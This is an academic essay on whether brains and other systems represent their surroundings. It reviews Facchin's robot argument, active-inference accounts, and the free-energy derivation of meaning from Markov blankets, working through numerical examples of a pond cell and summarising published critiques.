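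Downey's treatment of the winning hypothesis is also his weakest step, because it works only for someone who already accepts an ecological or enactive view of the mind. The comparison with the bubbles is limited too, because the child's game would work equally well if the child pretended the bubbles were pirates, whereas realists claim that an animal's success depends on what its model matches. If experimenters could make the match worse and the animal then failed in the ways one would expect from the mismatch, it would be hard to call the match imaginary.

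### Facchin's robot

Facchin grants that the candidate representation is the whole model, and he accepts the realists' theory of content. He then looks for a representation in a very simple system that minimises prediction error, a network that the engineer Simon Bovet built to control robots.

The network has a section for each of the robot's senses and another for its motors. Each section contains five groups of artificial neurons. In the section for vision, they work as follows:

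| Group | What its activity reflects |
|---|---|
| Current state | The camera image now |
| Delayed state | The image one time step earlier |
| State change | The difference between those two images |
| Virtual state | The image expected, given what is happening in the other sections |
| Virtual change | The difference between the current and expected images, which is the prediction error |

As the robot moves, the network learns which changes in one section go with which states in another. For example, the image expands when the motors push forward, so the connections linking those two events grow stronger. An error in one section then produces predictions in the others. The motor section's predictions drive the motors directly, and the robot moves until its sensor input matches the network's predictions.

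In one experiment, Bovet used a robot to imitate a female cricket approaching a singing male. When the cricket turns towards the song, the scene sweeps across her eyes in the opposite direction, which would normally trigger a reflex that turns her back. To reach the male, she has to suppress the reflex by predicting the sweep. The robot had a camera, motors, a battery sensor and a light sensor that stood in for hearing. During training, its battery level rose whenever it reached the light source. Bovet then raised the network's predicted battery level. The resulting error led the network to predict the sensations of approaching the source, and the robot set off towards it.

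Bovet also added noise to the motor section, which made the robot swerve. When he cut the connections between the motor and visual sections, the reflex interfered with the approach, and the robot zigzagged and often failed. With the connections intact, the robot predicted the visual effects of its own turns and went quickly to the source. Those connections therefore worked as a small generative model.

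Facchin argues that the model contains no representational vehicle:

1. A vehicle must have a definite content that concerns something beyond the sensors.
2. According to the realists, it gets this content from an exploitable similarity to that thing.
3. A similarity is exploitable only if the thing matters to the system's task functions.
4. The network's task functions concern only the states of its own sensors and motors.
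5. Therefore nothing in the network has the required content.

The argument depends mainly on the fourth premise. Facchin supports it with Bovet's descriptions, in which each visual neuron is supposed to match the brightness of one pixel and the robots have no particular task. He also argues that the network couldn't have acquired a function tied more closely to the outside world by learning, because it only strengthens connections between things that occur together and doesn't select responses for their effects.

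He also argues that a network's connections don't fit the one-to-one pairing of parts that a structural similarity requires. The network stores everything it learns in the same connections, so each one would have to correspond to several things at once. If realists relax the one-to-one requirement, each connection represents "this or that", and the problem of indeterminate content returns.

Facchin thinks his conclusion probably extends to brains, though he says he can't prove it. Theorists say the function of predictive systems is to minimise prediction error, which concerns sensory signals. They also describe perceptual illusions as the best percepts available. Facchin argues that if the visual system's function were to track the world, it would be malfunctioning whenever it produced an illusion, so the illusion wouldn't be the best percept available.

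Realists can best reply by rejecting the fourth premise for animals. A designer can decline to give a robot a purpose, but natural selection favoured brains that kept animals fed and away from predators. Williams describes reducing prediction error as a means of staying alive, and a mechanism can have both functions. Facchin objects that the brain has access only to its sensory signals, but a smoke alarm has access only to the air in its chamber, and its function is still to warn of fires. The argument from illusions is no stronger. Lungs under water fail to supply oxygen, but they aren't defective and supplying oxygen is still their function. A healthy visual system may likewise fail to perform its function in misleading light.

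This reply doesn't show that brains contain maps, but Bovet's robots weaken one common argument that they must, which is that a system needs to consult an offline model of absent things to deal with them successfully. The robots also learned to find a reward in a T-shaped maze, although their sensors couldn't detect the reward when they chose an arm. They had learned to expect a certain shift in the camera image after touching a cue, and turning to produce that shift took them into the correct arm.

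### A compromise within active inference

In *Representation Wars*, Constant, Clark and Friston (2021) argue that each side is right about a different part of the brain's model. They count a process as representational if it is about something else and can be right or wrong about that thing.

Perception qualifies as representational because the brain forms an estimate, Q(s), of the hidden state s behind an observation o, and brings it as close as it can to P(s|o), the probability of each hidden state given the observation. Planning also qualifies, because the brain estimates which hidden states would follow from each possible course of action and uses those estimates to choose. The representations are thus the probability distributions over present and future hidden states, even if the process that improves these distributions is not representational when taken by itself.

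Constant and colleagues use the term "deontic actions" for cases such as a driver stopping at a red light at four in the morning, with nobody about. The driver may be following a socially learned habit, in which the model links the observation directly to a course of action. Because the driver doesn't need to estimate any hidden state or compare possible futures, they hold that the link between the light and stopping represents nothing. The same model can contain both this direct link and a route that relies on such estimates and comparisons.

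Hohwy has objected to such proposals, arguing that a person must first work out whether a situation calls for the habit, which requires a rich model. Constant and colleagues answer that habits run as long as errors are of the expected kind, and that surprising errors bring in more of the model. People also place cues in their surroundings that reduce the need for inference, such as warning triangles around a broken-down car. Constant and colleagues concede that learning a habit requires representation, that nobody has identified the neural pathway for the deontic route, and that it is unclear which behaviours use which route.

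The representational half of the compromise has a further difficulty. P(s|o) is a probability under the agent's own model, and Constant and colleagues acknowledge that "getting it right" here means getting it right by one's own beliefs. Someone with a badly mistaken model could match P(s|o) perfectly and still see things that aren't there, whereas the map theorist wants correctness about the world. A deflationist can accept a comparison between two probability distributions as mathematical content and say that calling one of the variables a state of the world is a gloss. The compromise specifies where in the model to look for representations, but it doesn't refute someone who denies that they are there.

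### What structure contributes

Realists have mostly assumed that structure gives a map an advantage over a detector. Mann (2025), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, asks what the advantage is. He uses mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about one thing by observing another:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x,y) log₂ [p(x,y) / (p(x)p(y))]

The sum has one term for each combination of outcomes, which compares how often that combination occurs with how often it would occur if the outcomes were unrelated. If a light turns green whenever a fair coin lands heads and red whenever it lands tails, the light carries one bit of information about the coin.

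Mann argues that relations carry information in the same sense. The position of one dot above another on a map, for example, carries a measurable amount of information about whether one village lies north of the other. Structure can therefore add information, but Artiga and Martínez (2025) observe in *Editors' introduction* that some unstructured set of signs could always carry the same amount. A map of ten villages gives the distances between all 45 pairs, and a list of 45 numbers can give the same distances.

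The map is presumably better because it is easier to use than the list. Adding an eleventh village takes one more dot on the map but ten more entries in the list. Mann considers whether computational complexity theory, which studies how the time and memory needed to solve a problem grow with its size, can make this idea precise for cognitive maps. He concludes that we can't yet say it does.

Information alone therefore doesn't distinguish maps from detectors, and some theorists doubt that the distinction is sharp. Facchin notes in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that some philosophers regard structural representations and indicators as the same thing. Maley argues in *Structural Representation is Analog Representation* that structural representations are just analog representations, a class that includes the liquid thermometer. If thermometers represent in the same way as maps, realists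 have to base their case on how a system uses the structure.

*Meaning from matching* (Mamak and Miłkowski, 2025) bases its account of that use on correspondences between two ways of classifying things. When a computer reads a typed page, for example, the correspondence is perfect if a character in the file counts as an "A" exactly when the ink mark it came from is shaped like an "A". Brains need only partial correspondences, and the same neural activity can take part in several of them. A representational mechanism compares these correspondences, treats inconsistency between them as a sign of error, and changes the animal's readiness to act. In predictive processing, the mechanism would refer to the causes of sensation, describe them through its predictions, and evaluate those descriptions through its prediction errors. Mamak and Miłkowski say this is only a sketch until someone specifies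 the components and a phenomenon for them to explain.

Mamak and Miłkowski present their framework as an answer to critics such as Facchin, because it gives content a causal role in the operation of the whole network. But Bovet's robot also compares channels. It detects a mismatch between its camera input and the input predicted from its motors, and moves to remove the mismatch. Mamak and Miłkowski could accept that the robot represents. If they don't, they need to explain what it lacks, and they can't do that by appealing only to consistency between channels. Their mechanisms must also refer to a target, and the robot's channels would agree equally well whether they concerned the source it was approaching or only pixels and motors.

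## The free-energy derivation of meaning from internal states

In *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020) use statistics to explain what connects an internal state to something outside the system. They start from Friston's free-energy principle, according to which a system that keeps its form and its boundary behaves as if it were minimising variational free energy. They conclude that the internal states of such a system are about its surroundings in a modest, mathematical sense.

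An imaginary single cell living in pond water with varying amounts of sugar makes the argument easier to follow. Sugar binds to receptors on the cell's surface, and their activity changes the concentration of a signalling molecule inside. Is the molecule's concentration about the sugar, and if so, what makes it so?

### The steady state

To describe the cell mathematically, we list every quantity that can change, such as the sugar outside, the activity of the receptors and the concentration inside. Each quantity is one dimension of an abstract space called the state space. A point in this space gives the value of every quantity at one moment, and the point moves as those values change.

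A drop of ink in water spreads until it is evenly mixed, which is equilibrium. An organism that reaches equilibrium with its surroundings is dead. A living cell avoids this by exchanging matter and energy with its surroundings, and it keeps returning to a limited region of its state space. Ramstead and colleagues identify this region with the cell's phenotype, its characteristic states.

The cell spends far more time in some states than in others. The nonequilibrium steady-state density, p(x), describes how likely the cell is to be in each state at a random moment. The density is called steady because these probabilities stay the same even as the cell changes.

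If a system has such a density, its motion must take a certain form:

ẋ = f(x) + ω, with f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x) and ℑ(x) = −ln p(x)

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state x changes, f(x) is the systematic part of the change, and ω stands for random fluctuations. The surprisal ℑ(x) is high for improbable states, and ∇ℑ(x) points in the direction in which it rises fastest. The term with Γ, which depends on the size of the fluctuations, moves the system back towards its more probable states and so offsets the scattering the fluctuations cause. The term with Q moves the system among equally probable states, as in a biological cycle.

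If a single quantity x is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, its surprisal is x²/2 plus a constant. The slope of the surprisal is x, so the systematic part of the motion is −Γx. The quantity drifts back towards 0, twice as fast from 2 as from 1. The equation describes how anything with a steady state has to move on average, and such a thing will look as if it were avoiding improbable states. It does not explain why a cell has a steady state.

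### The Markov blanket

The authors next separate the system from its surroundings by dividing all the states into four groups. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, illustrate the groups with a cell:

| States | In a cell | What directly influences them |
|---|---|---|
| External (η) | The surroundings | External, sensory and active states |
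| Sensory (s) | The cell surface | External, sensory and active states |
| Active (a) | Filaments beneath the surface that move the cell | Sensory, active and internal states |
| Internal (μ) | The chemistry inside | Sensory, active and internal states |

The sensory and active states together make up the Markov blanket, b. Internal and external states affect each other only through it. The 2020 argument therefore takes them to be conditionally independent:

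p(η, μ | b) = p(η | b) p(μ | b)

Once we know the state of the blanket, learning the internal state gives us no further information about the external state. If we don't know the blanket state, the two are statistically dependent, because the signalling molecule inside the cell rises and falls with the sugar outside.

Ramstead and colleagues use the blanket to stipulate what counts as the system. The blanket is a boundary between variables and need not coincide with a surface in space (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2022, *On Bayesian Mechanics*), though a cell membrane is a convenient illustration.

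### Two probability densities

A numerical example shows how the blanket links the inside to the outside. Let η be the amount of sugar relative to its usual level, with mean 0 and variance 1. For simplicity, the blanket has only a sensory part, the receptors, whose activity b equals η plus noise of variance 1. Let the internal state μ fluctuate around an average of 0.8b.

The variance of b is 2, and half of it comes from the sugar. So if we know only the receptor activity, our best estimate of the sugar is b/2. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of ½. Each blanket state therefore goes with an average internal state and also with a probability distribution over the sugar:

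| Receptor activity (b) | Average internal state | Mean of the sugar, given b | Variance of the sugar, given b |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.8 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 1 | 0.5 |

We can now skip the first column and read across from the second to the others. An average internal state of 0.8 corresponds to a distribution with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5. In general, the mean is 0.625 times the average internal state. On this account, an internal state "stands for" something in the sense that its average corresponds to a distribution in this way.

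The derivation relies on two densities, both present in the example. The steady-state density over external and blanket states, p(η, b), serves as the generative model because it specifies how sugar levels and receptor activity are related. The variational density, q(η), is the distribution over sugar levels that the average internal state specifies. Theorists call q a Bayesian belief, but they mean only a probability distribution, so a cell can have one without thinking.

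The cell also does not have to store the generative model or calculate with it. Ramstead and colleagues say that a system "entails" its generative model, meaning that the system's motion fits the model whether or not anything inside the system calculates the probabilities.

The 2020 paper's appendix says that such a pairing of average internal states with distributions must exist wherever there is a blanket. Da Costa, Friston and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes*, worked out when the pairing exists for Gaussian systems like this one. They call the rule that maps the expected internal state to the expected external state a synchronisation map. This map exists only if any two blanket states with the same expected internal state also have the same expected external state.

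Our cell passes this test. It would fail if the signalling molecule did not respond to the receptors and always averaged 0, because the same internal average would then go with every sugar level. Some information can be lost without destroying the map. Da Costa and colleagues note that the pathways from the eye compress the signals from its receptors, so different patterns of light can produce the same signal in the visual cortex. The map still exists if those patterns also come from the same expected scene. Da Costa and colleagues also prove that if the relevant couplings are random and the blanket has no more dimensions than the interior, the condition holds with probability 1.

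### Free energy

Variational free energy measures how well a belief q fits a blanket state b:

F = KL[q(η) || p(η|b)] − ln p(b)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **q(η)** is the belief, the distribution over external states that the average internal state picks out.
- **p(η|b)** is the distribution over external states that follows from the generative model once b is known. Statisticians call it the posterior.
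- **KL[q || p]** is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) when external states are drawn from q. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.
- **p(b)** is the probability density of the blanket state at the steady state, and **−ln p(b)** is its surprisal.

At b = 1 in our example, p(b) is about 0.22 and the surprisal is about 1.52. If the belief had a mean of 1 instead of the correct 0.5, with the same variance, the divergence would be 0.25 and the free energy would be about 1.77. With the correct mean, the divergence is zero and the free energy falls to 1.52. It can't fall further while b stays the same, because free energy is never lower than surprisal.

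The same quantity can also be written as inaccuracy plus complexity. Inaccuracy measures how poorly the sugar levels in the belief account for the receptor activity. Complexity measures how far the belief has moved from the usual distribution of sugar, which has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A good belief therefore explains the signal without departing from prior expectations more than necessary. For the correct belief at b = 1, inaccuracy is about 1.29 and complexity is about 0.22.

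Ramstead and colleagues define q(η) as equal to p(η|b), which makes the divergence zero and free energy equal to surprisal. A system at steady state tends to reduce its surprisal, so its internal and active states also tend to reduce free energy. Because statisticians improve their beliefs by reducing this same quantity, Ramstead and colleagues conclude that the internal states will look as if they were inferring what lies outside, and the active states as if they were acting on the result.

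The "as if" matters because a statistician usually starts with a poor q and improves it by shrinking the divergence, whereas in this derivation the divergence is zero by definition.

### Two ways of measuring distance

Ramstead and colleagues find the source of meaning in two information geometries. An information geometry is a way of measuring how far apart probability distributions are. It starts from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between one distribution and a slightly different one, and asks how quickly the divergence grows as the difference increases. The authors define one such measure for each of the two things an internal state can tell us about:

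g(λ) = ∇²KL[p_λ′(μ) || p_λ(μ)] (intrinsic)

g(μ) = ∇²KL[q_μ′(η) || q_μ(η)] (extrinsic)

The symbol ∇² stands for the rate at which the slope changes at the point where the two distributions coincide. The intrinsic geometry, which belongs to ordinary thermodynamics, concerns the probabilities of the internal states themselves. In it, λ stands for quantities such as pressure that determine those probabilities. The extrinsic geometry concerns beliefs about external states, and in it the internal states serve as λ.

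In the cell, suppose the internal state fluctuates around its average with a standard deviation of 0.4. When b goes from 0 to 1, the average moves from 0 to 0.8, which is two standard deviations, so the intrinsic distance is 2. The mean of the belief about sugar moves from 0 to 0.5. The belief's standard deviation is about 0.71, so the extrinsic distance is also about 0.71.

If the chemistry were twice as noisy, the intrinsic distance would drop to 1, but the extrinsic distance would stay the same. The size of a physical change thus depends on whether we treat it as a change in the cell's chemistry or as a change in a belief about the pond.

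In his monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston had already concluded from this kind of mathematics that the blanket lets us speak of internal states as representing external ones "in a probabilistic sense". The 2020 paper develops this remark into a theory of content. It answers the standard objection that one thing can vary with another without meaning it by arguing that the dynamics of any living system come with an extrinsic geometry, which relates its internal states to its surroundings. On this account, the system's description already includes a semantics, so no observer has to add one.

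In the example, though, the extrinsic geometry follows entirely from how sugar, receptors and signalling molecule vary together. The reply succeeds only if covariation organised in this way is more than covariation, which critics dispute.

### Why only the average carries the belief

The authors stress that the derivation pairs beliefs with the average internal state for each blanket state, not with individual internal states. At b = 1, the signalling molecule averages 0.8, but at a given moment it might be at 0.4 or 1.2. Multiplying those values by 0.625 would give beliefs with means of 0.25 and 0.75. But the receptors are in the same state both times, so the correct distribution still has a mean of 0.5.

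All the internal states that occur at b = 1 therefore count as ways of having the same belief. Ramstead and colleagues compare this to functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its relations to inputs, outputs and other states. On that view, physically different configurations can realise the same mental state, just as many chemical configurations here can realise one belief about the sugar.

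The comparison isn't perfect, because a momentary value of 0.8 can also occur when b is 0.5 and the average is 0.4, in which case the belief has a mean of 0.25. So the chemistry at one instant doesn't determine which belief the cell has, and we also need the state of the blanket. This makes the average an unusual vehicle because, unlike the firing of an edge-sensitive neuron, an average over what the chemistry might have been isn't a physical event that happens at a particular time, although in a large system with little noise the actual state will stay close to it.

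### Hidden causes that need not exist

So far η has stood for real sugar in a pond, but in their account of content the authors call external states "fictive".

Ramstead and colleagues draw on the way statisticians use generative models. A statistician writes down several hypotheses about the process that produced some data and scores each by how well it explains the data. The hidden causes in these models are guesses, and Ramstead and colleagues treat the external states in an organism's generative model in the same way. These states don't have to correspond to anything in reality. They exist only relative to the model and the phenotype, and they matter only as long as they help produce behaviour that suits the circumstances.

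Positing a hidden cause can guide behaviour well even when that cause is not real. For example, people once blamed malaria on bad air from marshes, so they avoided marshes at night, which kept them away from the mosquitoes that actually spread the disease.

On the free-energy account, an organism's internal states are more like an ontology than a reconstruction of the world. An ontology here is the set of categories the organism uses to sort its sensory input, many of which it learns through experience. On this view, asking what an internal state is about means asking which hypothesis it belongs to.

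The theory therefore no longer needs a real object for every content, which helps with contents like the Tooth Fairy. But this also changes the role of η, because the account of the steady state treats external states as physical states that act on the receptors, while the account of content treats them as hypotheses. If the sugar is only a hypothesis, then the equation q(η) = p(η|b) relates two parts of a model, and the theory still has to explain how the cell is connected to the pond.

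### Egan's five components in the new theory

Ramstead and colleagues present their theory as an amended version of Egan's. They keep her view that content is mathematical and match each of the five components of her computational theory proper to something in the free-energy principle:

| Egan's component | Its counterpart in the 2020 paper |
|---|---|
| Mathematical function | Variational free energy |
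| Algorithms | Gradient descent, which means moving step by step in the direction that lowers free energy |
| Representational structures | The internal states |
| Computational processes | Active inference |
| Ecological component | The two information geometries |

The important change, in the last row, is that Ramstead and colleagues move aboutness from the gloss into the theory proper. Egan leaves any statement about what a state represents to the gloss. Ramstead and colleagues think she gives too little weight to the ecological component, and they repeat Hutto and Myin's point that a mere gloss gives little reason to posit representations. In their version, the external states in the generative model define the ecological component in purely mathematical terms.

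Egan would say that the cell's mechanism computes a certain function and that sugar levels normally correlate with receptor activity. She would add "and so it represents sugar" only as a gloss for readers who want to know how the cell finds food. Ramstead and colleagues would say that the average internal state already encodes a belief about η. But the mathematics contains only the variable η, and someone still has to identify η as sugar. An Egan-style deflationist could accept the whole derivation and treat that identification as the gloss.

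### An organism-centred fictionalism

Ramstead and colleagues call their position organism-centred fictionalism, or instrumentalism. Fictionalists usually hold that scientists use the fiction. The philosopher Thomas van Es had pointed out that writers on the free-energy principle leave it unclear whether scientists use generative models to describe organisms or organisms use them to stay alive. Ramstead and colleagues hold that organisms use them. An organism's acting body has a statistical structure that we can interpret as a model, and this structure drives what the organism does next.

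Unlike ordinary fictionalists, Ramstead and colleagues hold that internal states really carry content, and they apply the word "fictive" to what the content is about. They variously describe their view as "weakly deflationary", as a nuanced realism and as "organism-centered functionalism", and they allow that it may be compatible with some versions of the map account. They say that what we call the states that carry content may be a matter of preference.

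They also argue that we should call these representations phenotypic instead of neural, "if they are representations at all". Neurons don't appear in the derivation, which applies to all the internal states of whatever the blanket encloses. In an animal the vehicles would therefore include states of the body, and a cell with no nervous system could have representations too. They enjoy the irony that this defence of representation comes from the embodied and enactive tradition, which has usually opposed representations.

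How much the new name changes depends on where we draw the Markov blanket. In one of the paper's own illustrations, the blanket surrounds the brain, so the internal states are still neural. Wherever we draw it, the theory assigns content to the internal states as a whole, whereas neuroscientists ordinarily want to know what one cell or group of cells represents.

### What the authors concede

Ramstead and colleagues accept that the content they derive is not propositional. Unlike a proposition such as "there is sugar to the left", a probability density is neither true nor false. In their words, it represents how variables vary together. They agree with Hutto and Myin that propositional content requires practices that depend on language, such as telling the truth and telling stories. The theory therefore doesn't explain how a person's belief that the stairs are steep could be true.

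Misrepresentation is a more serious gap, since explaining it is one of the authors' own four requirements for a theory of content. They call it an outstanding issue. They agree with critics that the information measures used under the free-energy principle capture only covariation, which isn't enough to explain how a state could get something wrong, but they think this picture is incomplete. Free energy compares the sensory data an organism gets with the data it should expect if its hypothesis is right. If free energy is high, the hypothesis explains the data badly and another might do better. They suggest that a theory of misrepresentation could build on this comparison.

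The cell example shows how much such a theory would have to add, because free energy here measures how unusual a signal is, not whether the belief about the pond is wrong. Suppose noise makes b = 1 while the sugar is actually at −1. The belief is centred on 0.5, well above the true value, but the free energy is the same 1.52 as before, since the formula for F doesn't contain the true level. If the sugar is instead at 2 and noise pushes b up to 4, the belief is centred exactly on the true value, yet the free energy rises to about 5.27 because such a strong signal is rare.

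### From states to paths

The 2020 derivation relies on a steady state, which is a strong assumption for an organism that grows, learns and ages. Theorists have since restated the argument in terms of paths, which are whole courses of events, such as the rise and fall of receptor activity over a second. Each path has a probability.

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, give the fullest version. They describe a short stretch of a path by its present value, its rate of change, the rate at which that rate changes, and so on. If receptor activity is at 1 and rising steadily by 0.5 per second, for instance, it will reach 1.1 after a fifth of a second. A list of such numbers can stand for a path, which lets the authors reuse much of the earlier mathematics. The new argument runs as follows:

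1. No internal state directly influences an external state, or the reverse, and the random fluctuations on each are independent.
2. Internal and external paths are therefore independent, given the path of the blanket.
3. For every blanket path there is a most likely internal path and a probability distribution over external paths.
4. If different blanket paths always lead to different most likely internal paths, each of these internal paths picks out one such distribution.
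5. The most likely internal path then encodes a belief about external paths, and it minimises a free energy defined over paths.

The argument doesn't assume a steady state. The belief now concerns how things are changing as well as how they are, so the cell's chemistry could encode that sugar is high and falling. The belief still belongs to the system's most likely path rather than its actual one. Friston and colleagues narrow this gap for large systems, where random fluctuations nearly cancel out, so the actual path stays close to the most likely one.

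They also distinguish several kinds of system. An inert system has no active states, so it does nothing that could show an observer that it is inferring anything. In "strange" systems, the active states affect the internal states only through the senses. Such a system's own actions are among the hidden causes of its sensations, so it has beliefs about those actions as well as its surroundings.

Paths also bear on whether "inference" is the right word when the divergence is zero by definition. In *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, Friston and colleagues ask whether the word is just "teleological window-dressing". They answer that the most likely internal paths match those of a Bayesian filter, which engineers use to track a changing quantity from noisy signals. A filter predicts the next value and corrects the prediction when the signal arrives. This is closer to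 the ordinary meaning of inference than zero divergence alone.

The same paper notes that the blanket is symmetrical, so we can swap the labels "internal" and "external" and repeat the whole derivation. In the cell example, the expected sugar level would then encode a belief about the signalling molecule, with a mean 1.6 times as large. This is awkward for a theory of meaning, because if the mathematics alone makes the cell's chemistry about the pond, it also makes the pond about the cell's chemistry.

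*On Bayesian Mechanics* sorts versions of the theory by their assumptions. In the most general, "path-tracking", internal paths follow external ones and no steady state is needed. The other two assume a steady state. In "mode-tracking", the most likely internal state follows a most likely external state that changes over time. In "mode-matching", the most likely external state has no dynamics. The paper puts simple linear systems in this last group and claims that the principle reveals nothing interesting about them. The cell example belongs there if its dynamics are linear. It shows how the pairing works but leaves out the active tracking that makes talk of inference attractive.

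Later texts mostly follow the path version. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience* (2024) starts with beliefs at a single moment, then uses paths to describe behaviour over longer periods. *Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (2026) states the blanket condition as independence given the blanket's path. *Design, Cups, and Blankets* (2026) applies the principle to product design and introduces it through paths of stationary surprisal. Inference still requires a map between inside and outside. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray–Scott Spots?* (2026), a study of spots that form and divide in a simulated chemical reaction, lists this map as a separate requirement because a blanket alone is not sufficient.

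The theory's proponents have also become more open about how little they mean by representation. *On the Map-Territory Fallacy Fallacy* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and Friston, 2022, revised 2025) bases its argument on a "deflated and naturalised" account of representation, in which any system that we can model as estimating some quantity counts as a representation of that quantity. The paper suggests replacing the word "belief" with "estimator", since "belief" has so many philosophical associations. It describes the free-energy principle as a map of the part of the territory that behaves as if it were a map, and adds that most things behave this way at some level of description.

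The 2020 paper made its claim about living systems, but *On Bayesian Mechanics* extends the principle to stones, over suitable periods of time, and says that the principle cannot distinguish living from non-living things. It presents this generality as a strength, because it means that cognition needs no special physics. In a theory of content, however, the generality is a weakness, because a kind of meaning that extends to stones does little to explain what is distinctive about the brain of someone walking down a staircase.

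## Objections to reading meaning off the mathematics

A theory that derives meaning from the free-energy principle fails if the mathematics doesn't apply to real organisms, or if it applies but establishes nothing about meaning. Ramstead and colleagues defend the claim that a system's average internal state encodes a belief about what lies outside its Markov blanket, and critics have raised both objections to it.

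### How many systems meet the conditions

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) examined a version of the theory that Friston published in 2013. They found that theorists had used "Markov blanket" for two different conditions, one causal and one statistical. The causal condition is that internal and external states do not influence each other directly. The statistical condition is that, once we know the blanket's present state, the internal state gives no further information about the external state. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither condition implies the other, using counterexamples with only four variables.

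The imaginary cell whose chemistry follows the sugar in its pond shows that conditional dependence does not require direct interaction. Suppose a burst of receptor activity changes the cell's chemistry and, through the cell's movements, the sugar outside. A moment later the receptors are back to normal, but the chemistry and the sugar still show the effects. Someone who knows only the present state of the receptors could then learn something about the sugar from the chemistry, even though neither acts directly on the other.

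Biehl and colleagues also showed that the 2013 paper's central lemma is false if taken at face value. According to the lemma, each internal state specifies a belief about the outside, and the system moves in the direction that lowers the free energy of that belief. For some systems that meet both blanket conditions, no such belief exists, and for others it can differ from the correct posterior by any amount. Friston had inferred that the belief must equal the posterior because the divergence between them doesn't change as the internal state changes, but a constant divergence need not be zero.

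Friston, Da Costa and Parr reply in *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle* (2020). They accept some of these points but deny that any of them undermines the principle. They restrict it to systems that meet both conditions and acknowledge that early presentations did not make this explicit. They also assign beliefs to average internal states, as in the 2020 theory of meaning.

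Biehl and colleagues agree that their counterexamples to the lemma don't affect beliefs encoded by averages, but they see a different problem with those beliefs. The average depends only on the blanket, so it can't contain information about the outside that the blanket lacks. In the pond cell, knowing the receptors' activity leaves a variance of 0.5 in our estimate of the sugar, while knowing only the noisier chemistry at that moment leaves about 0.56. So it is unclear why the belief should belong to the cell's interior and not to its surface. One could answer that the interior controls what the cell does next, but that is a claim about how the cell uses the state, and pairing states with probabilities doesn't establish it.

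Systems that meet all the conditions may also be rare. *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?* (Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues, 2021) analysed the simplest candidates, in which all influences are weak and effects are proportional to their causes. Very weak influences produce an approximate blanket, but an exact one appears only for special combinations of parameters.

The derivation that Aguilera and colleagues examined also requires that the circulating part of the motion, the term with Q, doesn't link different groups of states. They found that this makes the influences between groups symmetric, so if sugar affects the receptors, the receptors must affect the sugar equally strongly. Some influences have to disappear, including the direct effect of the receptors on the chemistry inside the cell. Real cells don't have this symmetry, since a receptor responds to sugar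 far more than it changes the amount of sugar in a pond. Friston, Da Costa and Parr allow some of the circulation that the older version excluded, but Aguilera and colleagues report similar problems with the newer version.

Aguilera and colleagues also doubt that free energy describes what such systems do. The derivation gives the average rate at which a state changes for a given blanket state. Some presentations confuse this with the rate at which the average state changes. Suppose the sugar drifts back towards its usual level at a rate equal to its distance from that level. When receptor activity is 1, the expected sugar level is 0.5, so on average the sugar is falling by 0.5 per second. But if receptor activity is rising by 0.4 per second, the expected sugar level is rising by 0.2 per second, so the average rate gives the wrong direction for the change in the expected level.

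In simulations with six variables, Aguilera and colleagues found that the trajectory calculated from average rates diverged from the true one, even when the random fluctuations were very small. In an example with two variables, the system spirals towards its resting point while the average rates point away from it. They attribute the failure to the averaging, which combines all occasions with the same blanket state and so discards the system's history. This is awkward for a theory that also derives meaning from histories of interaction.

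In *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima* (2022), Ramstead and Sakthivadivel grant that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state moves, but think the critics misinterpreted the relation between surprisal and free energy. *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) denies that lacking circulating links is a strict criterion for being a system.

The reformulation in terms of paths answers the criticism better. If we know the receptors' whole history, not just their present state, the earlier burst of activity no longer leaves an unexplained correlation between the sugar and the chemistry. *Probabilistic Principles for Biophysics and Neuroscience*, a doctoral thesis that helped rebuild the theory, describes the earlier principle as "a physicist's intuition" that still lacked rigorous foundations. Proponents now say the principle reveals little about simple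 linear systems. They may be right, but those are the systems in which we can check the argument exactly. Aguilera and colleagues also expect stronger and more complicated interactions to make the conditions harder to meet.

These critiques weaken the claim that organisms look as if they were inferring more than they weaken the pairing of internal states with probabilities. Aguilera and colleagues found that a map between average internal and external states exists in many linear systems and does not require a Markov blanket. A theorist of meaning could rely on this map alone and make a claim that holds very widely. But without the dynamics of inference, the map is only an orderly correlation, and the theory was meant to improve on correlation.

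### Boundaries in models and boundaries in the world

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s for reasoning with networks of probabilities. Suppose a doctor's model contains exposure to flu, flu itself, colds and fever. The blanket of the variable "flu" consists of its causes, its effects and the other causes of those effects, here exposure, fever and colds. Once the doctor knows these, nothing else in the model changes the probability of flu. Exposure, fever and colds make up the blanket in this statistical sense, but they do not form a physical boundary around the flu.

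Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021), in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call blankets of this kind Pearl blankets. They use "Friston blanket" for the more ambitious idea of a physical boundary between an agent and its environment, and argue that writers on the free-energy principle persistently confuse the two. They likewise distinguish inference *with* a model, in which a scientist uses a model to learn about an organism, from inference *within* a model, in which the organism itself infers what lies beyond its boundary. Only inference within a model could settle questions such as where the mind ends, and it needs philosophical premises that don't follow from the success of the mathematics.

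The distinction resembles van Es's question, in *Living Models or Life Modelled?* (2020), of whether scientists or organisms use the generative models. If scientists use the model, the sugar in it is their hypothesis, and they are the ones who mean sugar. If the cell uses the model, its states might mean something independently of what scientists mean, but then someone has to explain how a cell can use a model.

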